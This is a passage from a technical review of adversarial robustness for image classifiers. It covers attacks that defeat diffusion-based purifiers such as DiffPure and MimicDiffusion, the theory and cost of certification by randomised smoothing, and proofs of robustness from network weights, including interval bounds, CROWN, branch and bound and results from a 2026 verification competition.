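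Voting across runs only protects images that most runs still classify correctly. When most runs fail, voting makes a likely error nearly certain. Du and colleagues saw both effects when they combined 50 runs of DiffPure. Robust accuracy rose from 70.00% to 77.65% against ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.5, but fell from 43.53% to 41.76% against ℓ∞ perturbations.

Liu and colleagues suggested that there may be no perturbation that works well against all of the purifier's random draws. The ℓ∞ result shows that, for about half of the images, there is a perturbation that works against the average of 50 draws.

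### What is left of DiffPure

Du and colleagues attacked 510 CIFAR-10 images with 100 steps, averaging the gradient over 20 runs at each step. Kassis and colleagues attacked 256 images with up to 100 steps and used a larger classifier. Du's group combined runs by averaging the class scores, while Kassis's group counted votes.

| Test of DiffPure | Images | Runs that decide the result | Robust accuracy |
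|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | 512 | One | 70.64% |
| Du and colleagues | 510 | One | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues | 510 | Average of 50 | 42.75% |
| Kassis and colleagues | 256 | Majority of ten | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | 256 | Majority of 128 | 47.72% |
| Kassis and colleagues | 256 | Any of ten, at any attack step | 17.19% |

Once the runs are combined, the two studies agree well. The result for 50 runs falls between those for ten and 128, and sampling error alone is about four points either way for 510 images and six for 256. Li and colleagues had already found much the same in 2024. Their 200-step exact-gradient attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 45.83% on 512 images, and doubling the number of steps, or the number of runs per step, made no real difference.

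The ImageNet results are also close, although the samples are small. With the same type of classifier and a budget of 4/255, Du and colleagues measured 34% robust accuracy on 100 images, and Kassis and colleagues measured 29.69% on 256 images, using a majority vote over eight runs. Nie and colleagues had reported 44.39%.

The 17.19% figure comes from a harsher rule than "any of ten" suggests. At every step of the attack, the testers purified the current image ten times, and they stopped as soon as one run failed. An image could go through up to 1,000 runs, and a single chance failure partway through counted as a success for the attack. Even with one run per step, this rule gave 35.16%.

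Du and colleagues object that counting an attack as successful at the first such failure overstates its strength, since the same image may well be classified correctly when resubmitted. They regenerated the adversarial images of DiffAttack, another attack on purifiers, and tested them with fresh runs. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 55.49% with one run and 61.57% with 50, compared with 46.88% in the original DiffAttack paper. Kassis and colleagues themselves say, in the slides for their conference talk, that taking the worst result of several tests understates robustness.

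The relevant figure depends on where the attacker tests the images. If the attacker builds an image on a private copy of the system, a lucky run there is of little use, because the real system will draw different random numbers. If the attacker can send every attempt to the real system, lucky runs count and the right figure is about 17%. Both results are well below the 73.71% of the best adversarially trained network on the leaderboard.

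### What does DiffBreak's theorem prove?

The case for purification rests partly on the idea that purified images are natural images, so a perturbation cannot survive. Kassis and colleagues present as a refutation a theorem about an attacker who averages gradients through the purifier over many runs. As the theorem is worded, this attacker optimises the denoising network's weights and forces the purifier to generate adversarial images.

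The proof gives only the usual justification for EOT, which is weaker than the theorem's wording. It expresses the chance of a wrong answer as an average over the purifier's random draws, moves the gradient inside the average, and estimates the result from a number of runs. The attack changes the denoising network's input but never its weights. The theorem's stronger wording comes from writing the weights as a function of the input, which is only a choice of notation.

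The proof also puts no limit on how much accuracy remains. It would also apply to a smooth classifier that adds random noise to its input and takes a vote, and randomised smoothing can prove that small perturbations do not change such a classifier's answer. So the theorem establishes that gradients pass through the purifier and that averaging them gives the right direction, but not that an attack that follows them will succeed.

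The argument around the theorem is more convincing than the theorem itself. The guarantee of natural outputs assumes a denoiser that is accurate on every input, but the real denoiser is a neural network, which attackers can mislead. The experiments provide the evidence that they do. They also support a practical claim in *DiffBreak*, that a standard attack with correct gradients needs no additions designed for purifiers. After the gradient repairs, DiffPure's robust accuracy under a majority vote of ten was 39.45% against both the standard attack and DiffAttack, and 38.28% against DiffHammer, a difference of three images.

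### MimicDiffusion and the missing gradient

MimicDiffusion, a purifier whose reported robustness also disappeared, starts from pure noise and uses the incoming image only to steer the denoising. The MimicDiffusion paper reported robust accuracies of 92.67% and 92.26% on CIFAR-10 with two classifiers, around 20 points above the best adversarially trained networks.

Each steering step follows a gradient that moves the image closer to the input, so an attacker who wants to compute how the answer depends on the input has to take the gradient of a gradient. Common machine-learning software does not do this by default. The original test left out this calculation, which was the only path from the input to the answer, so the attack had no useful direction to follow.

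Kassis and colleagues restored the gradient path and ran AutoAttack with 128 runs per image. Robust accuracy under a majority vote was 25.78% and 27.73% for the two classifiers, well below the 47.72% of plain DiffPure. When a single misclassified run counted as a failure, it was 2.73% and 4.30%. The missing path had the same effect as gradient masking, except that here the testing software hid the gradient.

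An older purifier fell even further. It runs 1,500 steps of an energy-based model, a generative model that scores how unnatural each image is and moves images towards lower scores. Its reported accuracy under BPDA was 54.90%, which Du and colleagues reduced to 6.08% with exact gradients. They first had to retrain the model with smoother components because the original's second derivatives were zero. The retraining probably explains little of the drop, since the retrained model still had 49.80% accuracy under BPDA.

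### Tests of later purifiers

Designers of newer purifiers now mostly test them with exact gradients. ADBM's 47.7% robust accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations was measured with the exact-gradient attack that Li and colleagues had used on DiffPure. It is therefore more credible than the 70.64% first reported for DiffPure, although ADBM's own designers ran the test.

They also ran the attack on several rivals, and most of the claimed improvements on DiffPure did worse than DiffPure itself. DiffPure scored 42.2% in this comparison, a version with guidance scored 22.07%, and a purifier that uses optimisation to search for a more probable image scored 13.28%. TARO also purifies by optimisation, so Wesego and Rooshenas's warning about incomplete gradients matters for anyone who tests it.

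Purification's strongest results are against attacks that the defender did not prepare for. Li and colleagues compared ADBM and DiffPure with a leading 2023 network that was adversarially trained against ℓ∞ perturbations only. The ℓ1 norm in the table is the sum of the absolute changes to pixel values.

| Defence | ℓ∞, budget 8/255 | ℓ1, budget 12 | ℓ2, budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% |
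| DiffPure | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

The comparison is imperfect because it used AutoAttack against the adversarially trained network and PGD with EOT against the purifiers. Li and colleagues found that PGD with EOT is the stronger attack on purifiers, so each defence probably got the harder test. The gaps of more than 30 points are also too large for the choice of attack to explain. In this comparison, purification has an advantage when the defender does not know what kind of perturbation to expect.

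Purifiers also did well against attackers who could not compute gradients. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, ADBM's accuracy averaged 93.21% against three query-based attacks and one transfer attack, compared with 92.20% for DiffPure and 81.38% for the best adversarially trained network. But these attackers knew nothing of the purifier. The transferred images were made against an undefended network, and the query-based attacks had to compare scores that changed randomly from one query to the next. A black-box attacker who suspected a purifier could average several queries or build images against their own purifier.

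*NADD* reports higher figures than ADBM. It adds far more noise than DiffPure and relies on a correction to preserve the content of the image. During the early reverse steps, the correction pulls the image towards a random target that is close enough to the input to keep the object but far enough away to avoid copying the perturbation. The pull has to stop before the end, because leaving it on throughout made the purifier rebuild the perturbation and reduced robust accuracy to almost zero.

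The designers used a faster type of diffusion model with fewer than 38 steps so they could compute full gradients. The correction is a plain weighted average that does not need the gradient of a gradient, so it should not cause the problem that made MimicDiffusion fail. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations was 60.01% under PGD with EOT and 70.98% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack was the weaker test by 11 points, which fits its known unreliability on randomised defences.

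This makes the headline result for ImageNet less convincing. *NADD* claims a record 44.23% across both purification and adversarial training, but the figure comes from AutoAttack. The adversarially trained networks in the comparison are also old and score at most 39.11%, whereas the best in the tables by Croce and colleagues scores 59.68%. The 60% on CIFAR-10 would be a clear advance for purifiers if it holds up, but *NADD* leaves attacks tailored to the correction step to future research.

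### The low-frequency attack

Ordinary attacks change each pixel more or less independently, so the perturbation varies from one pixel to the next. Kassis and colleagues reasoned that the purifier's noise overwhelms such fine variations fairly easily, and that smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels should survive better. They adapted UnMarker, which two of them had developed to remove hidden watermarks from images.

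The attack first changes the pixel values directly and then passes the image through a chain of filters. A filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Normally, the same weights apply everywhere, but here every pixel has its own. The attacker adjusts all these weights, together with the direct changes, by following the gradient back through the purifier. The quantity to minimise is:

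classifier's margin for the correct class + c · max(LPIPS − 0.05, 0)

LPIPS measures the visible difference between two images by comparing how a neural network responds to them. The second term is zero while the altered image stays within the limit of 0.05 and grows quickly beyond it, at a rate set by the constant c. The attack discards any result that exceeds the limit.

Against DiffPure with a majority vote, this left robust accuracies of 2.73% and 3.13% (eight of 256 images) for two CIFAR-10 classifiers, and zero for all three ImageNet classifiers. Guided purification did no better, with at most one image per classifier still classified correctly. The votes were over 128 runs for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. Replacing the CIFAR-10 classifier behind DiffPure with an adversarially trained one did not help, and robust accuracy was 0.78%.

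This attack is not a fair test of robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. The LPIPS limit does not cap the change to any one pixel value, so the attacker may exceed the ℓ∞ limit used in the earlier tests. A robust accuracy of 3% under this attack therefore does not contradict the 40% or more under the ℓ∞ attack.

But purification's main selling point is that nobody has to specify the attack in advance, and Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure against the spatial attack StAdv. Its supporters should therefore expect attacks outside the usual norm budgets. Real attackers do not keep to an ℓ∞ limit anyway, since they only need a picture that looks right to people.

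The main doubt is whether the altered pictures look right. Kassis and colleagues took the threshold of 0.05 from earlier work and printed sample images, but did not run a new study with human viewers. LPIPS is also a neural network, so an attacker who optimises against it may find changes that it rates as small but people notice. This is a particular worry for 32 × 32 thumbnails, where smoothing a few pixels can remove much of an object. Kassis and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on a single measure and encourage tests with others.

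The low-frequency attack and StAdv both beat every purifier in the study under majority voting, but StAdv did more visible damage to the images. On ImageNet, the damage was so bad that Kassis and colleagues judged the images useless to an attacker. Bartoldson and colleagues had people label attacked images in their study of adversarial training, and doing the same for the low-frequency images would show how many of the attack's successes are real. Unless most of those images turned out to be spoiled, purification would still have a serious weakness to smooth changes.

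## How does randomised smoothing prove that a prediction cannot be changed?

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If one class wins by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no perturbation below a certain ℓ2 size can change the answer. The guarantee covers every attack within that size, including those not yet invented, so certified accuracy cannot later fall as DiffPure's first reported accuracy did. However, the method needs a lot of computation and, for large images, guarantees very little protection when perturbations are measured in ℓ∞.

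The first proofs for this method gave smaller radii than necessary. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the largest radius that can be proved from the votes alone.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let f be an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy of the image:

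g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + z) = c)

Here z is normally distributed noise, as in a diffusion model, with standard deviation σ. With pixel values between 0 and 1, σ = 0.5 is very heavy noise.

Let p_A be the probability of the winning class and p_B that of the runner-up. The theorem guarantees that g(x + δ) = g(x) for every perturbation δ with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

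Here Φ(s) is the share of a standard normal distribution below s, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. Most work treats all other classes as one, so p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.5 and a top-class probability of at least 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. Cohen and colleagues note that within an ℓ2 radius of 1, an attacker can change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each.

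The theorem holds for any base classifier f, including neural networks of any size or design and functions that are not neural networks.

### Why the worst case is a flat boundary

Suppose that f gives class A to at least a share p of the noisy copies of x. When an attacker moves the image to x + δ, the distribution of noisy copies also shifts by δ. The defender knows only p, so the proof has to consider every f that meets this bound and find the one for which the shift reduces A's share the most.

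For that worst f, the points labelled A are common in the old cloud and rare in the new one. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about telling two distributions apart, gives the exact recipe: rank all points by how much more likely they are in the old cloud than in the new one, and label them A from the top until the share reaches p. For two normal clouds of equal width, this likelihood ratio at a point u is

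exp((‖δ‖² − 2δ·(u − x)) / 2σ²)

The ratio depends on u only through δ·(u − x), which measures how far u lies from x in the direction of the attack. The points labelled A therefore form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

This reduces a problem with thousands of dimensions to one. For A to have a share of exactly p, the boundary must lie at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the image by ‖δ‖ brings it that much closer to the boundary, and A's share becomes

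Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

Class A keeps more than half the votes as long as ‖δ‖ is below the certified radius, σ · Φ⁻¹(p). In the example with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, a perturbation of length 0.5 cuts A's share to 91% at worst, and one of length 1 cuts it to 63% at worst. At length 1.2, just beyond the certified radius, the worst case is 47%, so A can lose.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius is tight. For any longer perturbation δ, some f has the same vote shares at x but a different winning class at x + δ. Proving a larger radius therefore requires information about f beyond its vote shares at x. For a linear classifier, which has a flat boundary, the formula gives the true distance to that boundary. Networks have more complicated boundaries, so a smoothed network may well be robust somewhat beyond its certified radius.

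### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it from samples. The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the candidate's votes.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's true share, with at most a 0.1% chance that the true share is lower.
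4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius that follows from the bound. Otherwise, abstain.

Step 2 uses fresh copies because reusing those from the first round would give too high an estimate for a class that won partly by luck. If the candidate wins 99,000 of 100,000 votes, the lower bound is about 0.989 and the radius at σ = 0.5 falls from 1.16 to about 1.14.

Even unanimous votes do not prove that the true share is 1. If the true share is p, the chance that all n votes agree is pⁿ. The lowest share that still gives unanimity a 0.1% chance is 0.001^(1/n), which puts a ceiling on the radius:

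| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on the share | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Ten times as many votes increase the largest radius that can be certified by only about half a σ. The practical way to certify larger radii is to add more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

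A certificate still has a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops proofs based on a network's weights instead, argues that this makes smoothing unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute, and that a lower error rate would take many more noisy copies. The first point is fair, but the number of extra copies needed is modest. With 100,000 unanimous votes, cutting the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the maximum certified radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ, and doubling the number of votes restores it.

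Predicting a class takes far fewer votes than certifying a radius. With 100 votes per image and σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet model took 0.15 seconds per prediction and was 65% accurate. It abstained on 12% of images, compared with 4% for 1,000 votes and 1% for 10,000. An attacker can raise these abstention rates, because a perturbation just inside the certified radius may leave the correct class with only slightly more than half the votes, which is too narrow a lead to confirm with a small sample. The guarantee therefore rules out the prediction of a different class, but the model may still abstain.

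### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same class 75% of the time. This classifier is useless, yet it receives a certificate for every image.

Adversarial examples can also have certificates. The image a deployed system receives may already be perturbed. If that image has a certified radius of 0.5 and the attacker's perturbation was shorter than that, the original image would have received the same label. If the perturbation was longer, the certificate may only show that a wrong label is stable. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because researchers measure it on clean test images with known labels, which a user doesn't have.

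Cullen and colleagues recommend that only trusted users see the certified radii, because an attacker can use them to guide the search for adversarial examples. Their criticism doesn't disprove the theorem, but it does mean that a certificate helps only when the defender has good reason to think that attackers will stay within the radius.

### Progress on ImageNet

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier labels noisy images correctly. An ordinary network usually fails to do so because it was not trained on them. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on images with the same noise that smoothing adds. Later methods combined noise with adversarial training, trained the network directly for a larger radius, or used several networks together.

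The table gives certified accuracy on full-resolution ImageNet. The second row shows the best result at each radius among the noise-trained methods that Carlini and colleagues compared.

| Base classifier | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained network, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Best noise-trained networks by 2022 | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
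| Diffusion denoiser and ordinary classifier, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Single network trained along diffusion paths, 2025 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | – |
| Diffusion denoiser and classifier trained on hard noise, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

No single system achieves all the figures in a row, because researchers report the best noise level for each radius. With σ = 0.25, the 2022 denoiser certifies 71.1% of images at radius 0.5 but none at radius 1, because the largest radius it can certify with 10,000 votes at that noise level is 0.80. Raising σ to 1 makes a radius of 3 possible but lowers clean accuracy from 82.8% to 60.0%.

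The large jump in 2022 came from Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, who trained nothing new. They put a publicly available diffusion model in front of a publicly available classifier and treated the pair as the base classifier f. The only adjustment was to match the two kinds of noise. Smoothing adds noise to the full-strength image, whereas a diffusion model expects an image that has also faded by a factor of √a(t). The defender chooses the time t at which

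σ² = (1 − a(t)) / a(t)

and multiplies the noisy image by √a(t). The diffusion model then estimates the clean image in one step, and the classifier labels the estimate.

Earlier researchers had trained denoisers for a single noise level, with much weaker results. Carlini and colleagues found that training on many noise levels helps even when the defender uses only one. On CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.5, an ordinary classifier was 60.1% accurate when a denoiser trained for that level cleaned the images first, and 72.3% accurate when a standard diffusion model did. The method does worst at large radii, which need heavy noise. Carlini and colleagues suggest that under heavy noise the diffusion model invents details that belong to another class.

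In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) addressed that weakness by training the classifier on the denoiser's mistakes. They draw random noise, adjust it with a gradient step so that the denoised image is harder to classify, and train on the result. This is adversarial training applied to the noise. Their figures are the highest in the table, but they come from only 100 images, so each could be off by up to about ten points. Their method scores one to seven points higher than their own run of Carlini and colleagues' method, which used a classifier trained on ordinary denoised images.

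A diffusion model can also be used as the classifier. For each class, it reconstructs the image as a member of that class, then predicts the class with the smallest reconstruction error. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proved that such a classifier has some robustness even without a vote, because it averages over noise internally. But this proof cannot give a certified radius above 0.39, and the average certified radius was 0.156.

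They got much better results by adapting the classifier to noisy images and adding randomised smoothing. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 82.2% at radius 0.25 and 70.7% at radius 0.5, compared with 79.3% and 65.5% for the best version of Carlini and colleagues' method. On ImageNet, it was 38.3% at radius 0.5 and 32.8% at radius 1, but the images were shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, so these figures are not comparable with the full-resolution results. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image takes about 100 million network evaluations, given 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 time steps and ten classes.

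### Why DiffPure comes without a proof

DiffPure also classifies images after adding and removing noise, but it offers no certificate. Its many denoising steps don't explain this, because the theorem allows f to be random, and so f could be a complete purifier with 100 noisy reverse steps followed by a classifier.

DiffPure does not provide a certificate because it normally purifies an image only once, and one answer gives no useful bound on p_A, the winning class's true share of the votes. Even ten unanimous answers show, at 99.9% confidence, only that p_A is above 0.501, which gives a radius of 0.003σ. A defender who ran DiffPure 10,000 times on an image and applied the confidence bound would get a valid certificate.

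*DensePure* uses a multi-step purifier. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, timed it on ImageNet with 10,000 noisy copies per image. Certifying one image took 17 minutes, or 52 minutes when the purifier ran five times on each noisy copy. One-step denoising with the same classifier took just under four minutes. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 57.0% for the faster version of *DensePure*, 64.6% for the slower version and 61.0% for one-step denoising. At every larger radius, one-step denoising was more accurate than both versions.

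Denoising in one step therefore makes the proof computationally practical, and it often makes the classifier more accurate than using several steps. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that the fresh noise in extra steps increases the variance and reduces clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues got better accuracy from several steps when they used a deterministic sampler instead. With σ = 0.5, one classifier's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images rose from 64.0% to 73.0%, but each copy required 35 network evaluations.

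Counting votes would still not certify DiffPure against the attacks usually used against it. Its CIFAR-10 noise corresponds to σ = 0.17 on the 0–1 scale, so even 100,000 unanimous votes would give a certified ℓ2 radius of at most 0.65. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, well over twice that radius.

### The limit for large images

The mismatch between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ grows with the size of the image. If an attacker changes all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image by the same amount, the ℓ2 length of the change is √150,528 (about 388) times that amount. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.5/388, or about 0.33/255, which is a third of one brightness step and a twelfth of the usual ImageNet budget.

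Covering the full budget of 4/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1. Even if all 100,000 votes agreed, σ would have to be at least 1.6, so the noise added to each pixel would typically be larger than the range from black to white.

Cohen and colleagues hoped that other kinds of noise might suit other norms better, but a simple base classifier shows why this is difficult for ℓ∞. The classifier adds up all d pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. Raising every value by r moves the total by d · r, but independent noise with standard deviation s on each value typically moves it by only √d · s. The attack therefore changes the majority vote once r exceeds about Φ⁻¹(p_A) · s/√d, almost regardless of the noise's shape. A proof that uses only the votes must also hold for this classifier, so it cannot certify a larger ℓ∞ radius. For a 224 × 224 image with s = 1 and 100,000 unanimous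 votes, the limit is about 2.5/255.

Three papers from 2020 proved that this difficulty is general. Kumar, Levine and colleagues, in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that for a broad class of noise that is independent across pixels, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Blum, Dick and colleagues, in *Random Smoothing Might Be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, showed that with any noise distribution, certifying a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every base classifier requires noise whose variance grows in proportion to d in almost every pixel. Greg Yang and colleagues, in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, found a similar limit for any method that relies only on vote shares.

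Blum and colleagues concluded that the noise must eventually make the image unreadable. Cohen and colleagues had already partly answered this by noting that larger pictures tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 picture gives a 56 × 56 picture with a quarter of the original σ. The large picture with σ = 2 is therefore at least as readable as the small one with σ = 0.5. The ℓ2 radius can grow fourfold, which exactly offsets the growth in the ℓ2 length of an ℓ∞ perturbation.

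By this argument, higher resolution need not reduce the ℓ∞ guarantee, but it does not increase it. Current systems are also far from tolerating such noise, since the 2022 denoiser already loses more than 20 points of clean accuracy when σ rises from 0.25 to 1. The impossibility results do not rule out proofs that use more than the votes, such as the network's weights.

### Cheaper certificates

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. At that rate, certifying the 50,000 validation images would take over 1,500 hours on one graphics chip (*RRISE*, 2026). Researchers have tried several ways to speed up certification, some of which weaken the guarantee.

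With a confidence bound that stays valid as votes accumulate, the defender can stop as soon as the result is clear without weakening the guarantee. In a 2026 comparison by Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, one such method cut the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds and changed certified accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

The defender can also certify a larger radius from the same votes by estimating the runner-up's share separately. If the top class has 60% of the votes and the runner-up only 10%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.77σ, whereas treating all the other classes as one rival gives 0.25σ. However, bounding every class separately makes each bound looser. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proposes a confidence interval that keeps most of the benefit at large radii without losing much at small ones.

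Another safe option is to reduce the computation each vote needs. Lei and colleagues trained a single network to denoise and classify in one pass. They first trained it to give similar internal representations to versions of an image at neighbouring noise levels, then trained it on the class labels. A mid-sized version certified an ImageNet image in six seconds with 10,000 votes, compared with almost four minutes for the diffusion denoiser. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 62.6%, slightly better than the denoiser's 61.0% in the same test but well below the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues reported with a stronger classifier.

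Replacing the votes with an estimate is riskier. *RRISE* proposes learning to predict the radius without thousands of passes through the network. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) treats the network as roughly linear around the image, calculates how noise would spread through it, and draws simulated votes from the result. This takes 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image instead of 123.5.

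But the confidence bound then covers the simulated votes rather than the network's real ones. The approximation is accurate when noise barely affects the output, which is generally not true of a network trained without noisy images. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, networks trained without noise classified 0.4% of ImageNet images correctly under ordinary smoothing at σ = 0.5, while the paper reported 67.0% for its own method. This gap suggests that the simulated vote does not describe the smoothed classifier, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it.

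Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, accept a weaker guarantee. They replace the vote with a quick test, such as whether the network's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using a sample of typical images so that, on average, the test wrongly approves a changed prediction on at most 5% of future inputs. On ImageNet, with a radius of only 0.14, the certificate took one network pass instead of 1,950, plus 50 passes to choose the label. It approved 56.11% of images, compared with 70.06% for ordinary smoothing.

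The 5% limit holds even if an attacker perturbs every image in the worst possible way, but it is an average over images and guarantees nothing about any particular one. An attacker who can choose which image to submit could look for ones on which the quick test fails.

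## How can robustness be proved from a network's weights?

A network's weights can be used to calculate a range for each class score that contains every value the score could take for images within the perturbation budget. The calculation covers all these images at once by passing the whole set through the network together. If the bottom of the correct class's range is above the top of every other class's range, no allowed perturbation can change the answer. Randomised smoothing doesn't use the weights this way, and its guarantee is based only on the classifier's votes.

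Such a proof involves no sampling, so an unlucky sample cannot make it wrong. But exact ranges take too long to compute for most networks, and ranges that can be computed quickly are often too wide to prove anything.

### Interval bounds

The simplest method, interval propagation, keeps a lowest and a highest value for every number in the network. Consider a network with two inputs and one output:

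y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. The calculation has three steps:

1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [1.3, 1.7], and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [0.3, 0.7].
2. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged.
3. The output y is at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

The true range is narrower. Since neither ReLU changes its input, y equals (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂), or 2x₂, which lies in [0.8, 1.2]. So y always stays above 0.7, but intervals cannot prove it because they give a lower bound of 0.6, which y could reach only if x₁ were 0.9 in the first term and 1.1 in the second.

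For a layer with weight matrix W and bias b, an interval with centre c and half-width r becomes one with centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. But every layer adds the same kind of error, and the final ranges are usually too wide to be useful in a deep network trained in the ordinary way.

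### Linear and semidefinite bounds

CROWN, a widely used method, bounds the output by linear functions of the inputs, so the two x₁ terms can cancel. In the example, it gives y = 2x₂ and therefore the exact range of y.

It becomes approximate when a ReLU's input can be either negative or positive. Let x₁ now range from 0.4 to 0.8, so that x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.2 to 0.4. The true range of y is still [0.8, 1.2], but intervals give [0.4, 1.4]. CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. For an input s between a negative l and a positive u, these are:

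α · s ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u · (s − l) / (u − l)

With l = −0.2 and u = 0.4, the upper line gives y ≥ x₁/3 + 5x₂/3 − 0.133, so y is never below 0.667. This bound is much better than 0.4 but still short of 0.7. The slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. Here α = 0 gives an upper bound of 1.4 for y, and α = 1 gives the exact maximum, 1.2. A refinement called α-CROWN uses gradients to search for good slopes.

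Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang proposed a semidefinite relaxation in 2018. It uses the fact that z = ReLU(s) exactly when z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z(z − s) = 0. The products in the last condition are hard to optimise over, so the method treats each as a separate variable and collects them in a matrix. It requires this matrix to be positive semidefinite, a condition that every matrix of actual products meets.

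The matrix includes products of different units' values, so the bound can capture how the units vary together, whereas CROWN bounds each ReLU separately. The drawback is the matrix's size, since 10,000 units give 100 million entries.

### Branch and bound

In the second example, the remaining error comes from a single ReLU, and splitting the problem into two cases removes that error. If x₁ − x₂ is negative, the ReLU outputs zero and y = x₁ + x₂. If x₁ − x₂ is positive, y = 2x₂. Both expressions are at least 0.8, which proves that y stays above 0.7.

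Branch and bound repeats this for larger networks. It computes a quick bound, splits on an uncertain ReLU if the bound is too loose, and drops each case once its bound is tight enough. With enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. But every split can double the number of cases, so 50 uncertain ReLUs could produce more than 10¹⁵ of them.

No known method avoids this kind of growth for every network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) credits Katz and colleagues with proving in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. It is this hard because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles such as 3-SAT, where the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "a or not b or c", the unit ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 if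 the clause fails and 0 if it holds, so the sum over all clauses is zero only when every clause holds. A second sum, from units that detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1, is zero only when every input is exactly 0 or 1. A program that could always tell whether some input makes both sums zero could therefore solve every such puzzle.

This is a worst-case result. But in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), four tools solved all 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables.

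### What current verifiers can handle

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics chips. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which two developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108. No team listed semidefinite relaxation among its methods.

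The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six groups of problems. The task in each problem is to determine whether any allowed perturbation can make the network violate a stated property, usually that it labels the input correctly.

| Networks | Weights | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
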